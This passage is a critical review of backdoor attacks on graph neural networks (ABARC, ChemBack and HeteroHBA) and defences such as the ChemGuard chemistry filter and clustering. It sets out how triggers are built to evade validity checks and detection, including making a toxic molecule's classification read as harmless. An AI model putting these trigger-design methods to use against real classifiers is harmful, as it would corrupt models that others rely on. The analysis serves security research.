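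### Limits on feature values

Dong and colleagues proposed an attack in March 2025 that keeps the trigger's features within plausible limits. They call it ABARC, for Adaptive Backdoor Attack with Reasonable Constraints. In graph classification it leaves every edge alone, because a change to the connections of three or four nodes is conspicuous in a small graph and may have little effect in a large one. It makes a trigger as follows:

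1. Choose a fifth of the graph's nodes at random, so that larger graphs get larger triggers.
2. For each feature, calculate the average over all nodes in the graph and add an offset.
3. Give every chosen node the resulting values.
4. Increase the offsets by greedy search as far as the limits allow.

Some limits come from what the features mean. A value must stay within the range found in the graph, and a feature that takes only whole numbers, such as an atomic number, must remain a whole number. The cosine similarity between the whole graph's features before and after the change must also exceed a threshold, 0.5 in the main tests.

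The attack needs no generator or surrogate model here. It adapts each trigger to the graph's size and feature values, without using a model's response to the trigger.

A trigger can stay within these limits and still be chemically wrong. In one example from the paper, the graph is a molecule of ten atoms, each with four features: its atomic number, its valence (the number of bonds it forms) and two coordinates. ABARC gives two of the atoms the atomic number 6, a valence of 1 and the position (15.64, 9.03). Each value passes because the limits apply to each feature separately, but together the values describe two carbon atoms with the wrong valence in exactly the same place.

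The similarity limit is also lenient. If all feature vectors have the same length and a fifth of the nodes receive features unrelated to their old ones, the similarity is still 0.8. When Dong and colleagues raised the threshold towards 0.99, the attack success rate fell noticeably. They show this only as a plot, so the size of the drop is hard to state precisely.

The table adds ABARC to the earlier comparison of GTA with the fixed subgraph. Randomised smoothing again deletes 40% of the nodes.

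| Attack | No defence | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed subgraph | 97.6% | 71.6% |
| GTA | 98.9% | 83.2% |
| ABARC | 98.6% | 95.5% |

Without a defence, the limits do not seem to reduce the attacker's success rate, but all three attacks are so close to 100% that a modest reduction would not show. ABARC's advantage under smoothing may come from the size of its triggers. In the protein dataset, graphs average 39 nodes, and a typical trigger has eight nodes with identical features, about five of which survive the deletion. A fixed feature pattern on the same number of nodes might survive just as well, but Dong and colleagues did not test one.

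### Feature triggers on single nodes

In node classification, ABARC changes the features of the victim node itself. The attacker uses GNNExplainer, a tool that identifies which features a trained GNN relies on, to select the most important 30% of the node's features, and sets them all to the same value. This step requires a trained model, so the attacker presumably needs a surrogate here. ABARC then deletes the edges between the victim and any neighbour whose cosine similarity to it is below 0.5, which reduces the dilution of the trigger. (One sentence in the paper describes deleting the similar neighbours instead, but the formula, the algorithm and the example all delete the dissimilar ones.)

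Without a defence, ABARC succeeded on an average of 98.6% of triggered nodes across three architectures and the Cora, CiteSeer and Flickr datasets, compared with 97.1% for GTA, 96.9% for UGBA and 56.7% for EXP, an earlier attack that puts a fixed pattern into a node's features. With smoothing as the defence, GTA fell to 85.1%, UGBA to 79.7% and EXP to 51.2%, while ABARC rose to 99.9%. The rise is plausible because smoothing removes some of the victim's edges at random, which further reduces dilution. ABARC's lead over EXP does not measure the value of adaptation alone, because EXP also differs in leaving the victim's edges in place.

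The deletions also make the attack less realistic. In a citation network, the attacker would have to remove references from published papers.

The similarity limit is doubtful here too. Suppose each feature is 1 if a document contains a certain word and 0 otherwise. If a document contains $n$ words and the trigger sets $m$ features to 1, the cosine similarity between the old and new features is at most $\sqrt{n/m}$ when $m$ is larger than $n$. In the paper's own example, $n = 2$ and $m = 3$, which gives 0.82. But Cora's vocabulary has 1,433 words, and a typical document contains fewer than 20 of them. If the trigger sets 30% of the features to 1, $m$ is about 430, so the similarity is at most about 0.2, below the stated limit of 0.5. The Cora settings therefore appear incompatible with the limit, and a document with 430 of the listed words would be easy to spot by counting them.

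### A chemistry check before training

Dong and colleagues concede that ABARC cannot achieve a high success rate if bonded atoms must have matching valences. They suggest filtering the data before training. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested such a filter, ChemGuard, in *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission*. Chemistry databases often describe a molecule with a string of characters as well as a graph. ChemGuard accepts a molecule only if standard software can turn the string into a valid molecule whose atoms and bonds match the submitted graph.

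The researchers applied the check to both training and test data for a two-layer GCN and tried to poison 10% of the training molecules. They also helped the older attacks by adding a program that finds atoms with free valences and assigns suitable bonds to the trigger. Their own attack, ChemBack, is designed to pass the check. Each cell shows the attack success rate without the check, then with it.

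| Dataset | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | ChemBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | 73% → 54% | 61% → 48% | 69% → 53% | 69% → 69% |
| BACE | 48% → 27% | 67% → 15% | 56% → 16% | 99% → 99% |
| SIDER | 66% → 50% | 86% → 53% | 50% → 45% | 99% → 99% |
| Tox21 | 43% → 17% | 97% → 23% | 53% → 18% | 82% → 82% |

With the check in place, GTA lost 20 points on average, DPGBA 24 and UGBA 43. Only 5% to 26% of these attacks' poisoned training molecules passed ChemGuard, a far smaller share than in the Android test, where the attack was designed to stay within the limits from the start.

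The true drop in attack success may be larger than reported. Nguyen and colleagues count a rejected test molecule as a failed attack, so the success rate cannot exceed the share of triggered test molecules that pass. Yet GTA still has a 54% success rate on BBBP, where only 8% of its training molecules passed. Either the test molecules passed much more often, or the calculation does not follow the stated definition.

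ChemBack shows that an attacker who plans for a validity check can pass it. It takes a small group of atoms from real molecules and attaches it to each host molecule by one valid bond. The same group, or a small family of groups, serves as the trigger for every molecule. ChemBack chooses triggers that make the altered molecules resemble those in the target class. It measures resemblance by Tanimoto similarity, the number of structural fragments two molecules share divided by the number found in either of them. For instance, if two molecules have 40 distinct fragments between them and share 30, their similarity is 0.75.

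The similarity criterion mainly helps conceal the attack. Without a defence, dropping the criterion lowered the success rate by at most one percentage point. Under Spectral Signatures, a defence that removes training examples with unusual embeddings, the success rate was between 69% and 99% with the criterion and between 29% and 42% without it.

ChemBack needs no surrogate model and no separate trigger for each molecule, so adaptation is not essential for a valid molecular backdoor. But the comparison doesn't show that generated triggers are worse. The other attacks' triggers were designed without chemical limits, which were added only afterwards, and Nguyen and colleagues did not train a generator under the same limits. ChemBack's limits can also make it less effective. On Tox21, its success rate is 15 points lower than UGBA's without the check.

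A valid fragment also doesn't guarantee a valid molecule. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an attack on models that generate molecules. Its triggers are plausible fragments, such as two bonded nitrogen atoms, but it inserts them regardless of the chemistry of the surrounding atoms. ChemGuard checks the whole molecule, which is a more realistic requirement.

Even a molecule that passes ChemGuard may be impossible to synthesise. It is also a different compound from the original, so if an attacker adds atoms to a toxic molecule and the model labels the result harmless, the model might be right, because the addition may have changed the toxicity. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not show the two compounds to be biologically equivalent. An attacker who only wants to corrupt a database can ignore this problem, but one who wants a particular toxic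 substance to pass as safe would have to test the altered compound in a laboratory.

### HeteroHBA: generating nodes of the right type

Heterogeneous graphs also restrict triggers because each type of node has its own features and can connect only to certain other types. The DBLP graph, for example, contains authors, papers, terms and conferences. An attacker can't make a new paper resemble the author it is attached to, as UGBA's similarity constraint would require, because the two have different features. According to *HeteroBA* (2025), attacks designed for graphs with a single node type rely on a uniformity that heterogeneous graphs lack.

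*HeteroHBA* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a generator that follows each dataset's node types. The trigger nodes are new papers in DBLP, where the task is to classify authors; new authors in ACM, where it is to classify papers; and new directors in IMDB, where it is to classify films.

A small fully connected network turns the victim's features into raw features $x$ for a trigger node. The attack then rescales them to match real nodes of the trigger's type:

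$$\hat x = \sigma_{real}\,\frac{x - \mu_{batch}}{\sigma_{batch}} + \mu_{real}$$

Here $\mu_{batch}$ and $\sigma_{batch}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the generated features in a batch, and $\mu_{real}$ and $\sigma_{real}$ are those of the real nodes. This step gives each trigger feature the same average and spread as in the real nodes, but individual values can still be impossible. Suppose a feature records whether a paper contains a certain word, and 10% of real papers contain it. The real mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so a trigger one standard deviation below its batch average receives the value −0.2, which ABARC's whole-number limit would rule out.

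To choose the trigger's connections, the attacker first collects nodes connected to the target class through real nodes of the trigger's type. In DBLP, these include the terms and conferences of papers by target-class authors. The attacker keeps the candidates that most influence the predictions of a surrogate model trained on the clean graph. The generator then combines the victim's features, the trigger's features and random noise into one vector and uses attention to score each remaining candidate against it. The trigger connects to the $K$ highest-scoring candidates.

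$K$ is the 90th percentile of the number of such links among real nodes of the trigger's type. This avoids unrealistic hubs, but every trigger gets the same, fairly high number of links, while most real nodes have few.

### The diversity loss and the training loop

A generator could satisfy all these rules by connecting every trigger to the same nodes. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues randomly hide some candidates' scores and add a diversity loss:

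$$L_{div} = \frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\max\big(0,\; \tilde p_i\cdot\tilde p_j - \tau\big)$$

$B$ is the number of triggers in the batch, and $\tilde p_i$ lists the connections of trigger $i$, scaled to length 1. The product $\tilde p_i\cdot\tilde p_j$ is the share of connections that two triggers have in common. If two triggers have four connections each and share three, and the margin $\tau$ is 0.5, the loss for that pair is 0.25. If they share two or fewer, the loss is zero.

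The loss rewards any difference between triggers, whether or not the difference suits their victims. Random noise and hidden scores alone could produce such differences, so varied connections do not show that the generator has adapted the connections to each victim.

The surrogate and the generator train alternately, as in UGBA, with $L_{div}$ added to the generator's loss. After training, a linear transformation adjusts the trigger features to bring their distribution closer to that of real features. The printed loss for this adjustment compares the adjusted triggers with other generated triggers instead of with real nodes. This is probably a misprint, since the text describes a comparison with clean data.

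### Results on heterogeneous graphs

Gao and colleagues tested three GNN architectures designed for heterogeneous graphs, with each class as the target in turn, and poisoned 5% of the classified nodes. The table shows average attack success rates. CGBA changes only features, and HGBA, from *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack*, uses fixed connections. The fourth column shows a version of HeteroHBA that selects existing nodes instead of adding new ones.

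| Dataset | CGBA | HGBA | HeteroHBA, existing nodes | HeteroHBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 40% | 54% | 77% | 98% |
| DBLP | 26% | 34% | 91% | 98% |
| IMDB | 58% | 64% | 70% | 96% |

HeteroHBA outperforms the static attack by a wide margin, but the budget favours HeteroHBA because Gao and colleagues give each attack the same number of victims, however many nodes and edges it adds for each. Results for the version that uses existing nodes also suggest that generated features are not always necessary. On ACM and DBLP, that version succeeded on more than 97% of victims with two of the three architectures, whichever class was the target, and failed mainly on the third, HAN.

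Most of the reported losses of clean accuracy are small, but some of the IMDB figures cannot be right. For one target class, the paper reports that the backdoored SimpleHGN model is 24.7 points more accurate than the clean one. It lists the clean model's accuracy as 79.1%, so the backdoored model would be 103.8% accurate.

Using the right node types does not make the changes feasible either. Directors in IMDB normally connect only to films, so the attacker would have to list an invented director on several existing films as well as on the victim. Adding a new paper to DBLP is more plausible, though a conference would have to accept it.

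Gao and colleagues also designed a defence that divides the nodes of each type into two clusters by their features and cuts off the smaller cluster if the two are far apart. HeteroHBA's success rates on ACM and DBLP were identical with and without this defence, presumably because it found no separate cluster and left the graph unchanged. On IMDB, its average success rate fell from 96% to 88%. UGBA and DPGBA averaged between 6% and 33% on the three graphs under the defence, but the paper gives no results for them without it. In the earlier study, UGBA performed poorly on heterogeneous graphs even without a defence, so the clustering may not fully explain its low success rates here.

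Older defences were more effective on IMDB. Outlier detection lowered HeteroHBA's success rate against HGT, another of the three architectures, from 100% to 72%, and pruning dissimilar edges lowered it to 73%. Gao and colleagues call the effect of these defences minor in most cases, but concede in their conclusion that defences that alter edges can noticeably weaken the attack.
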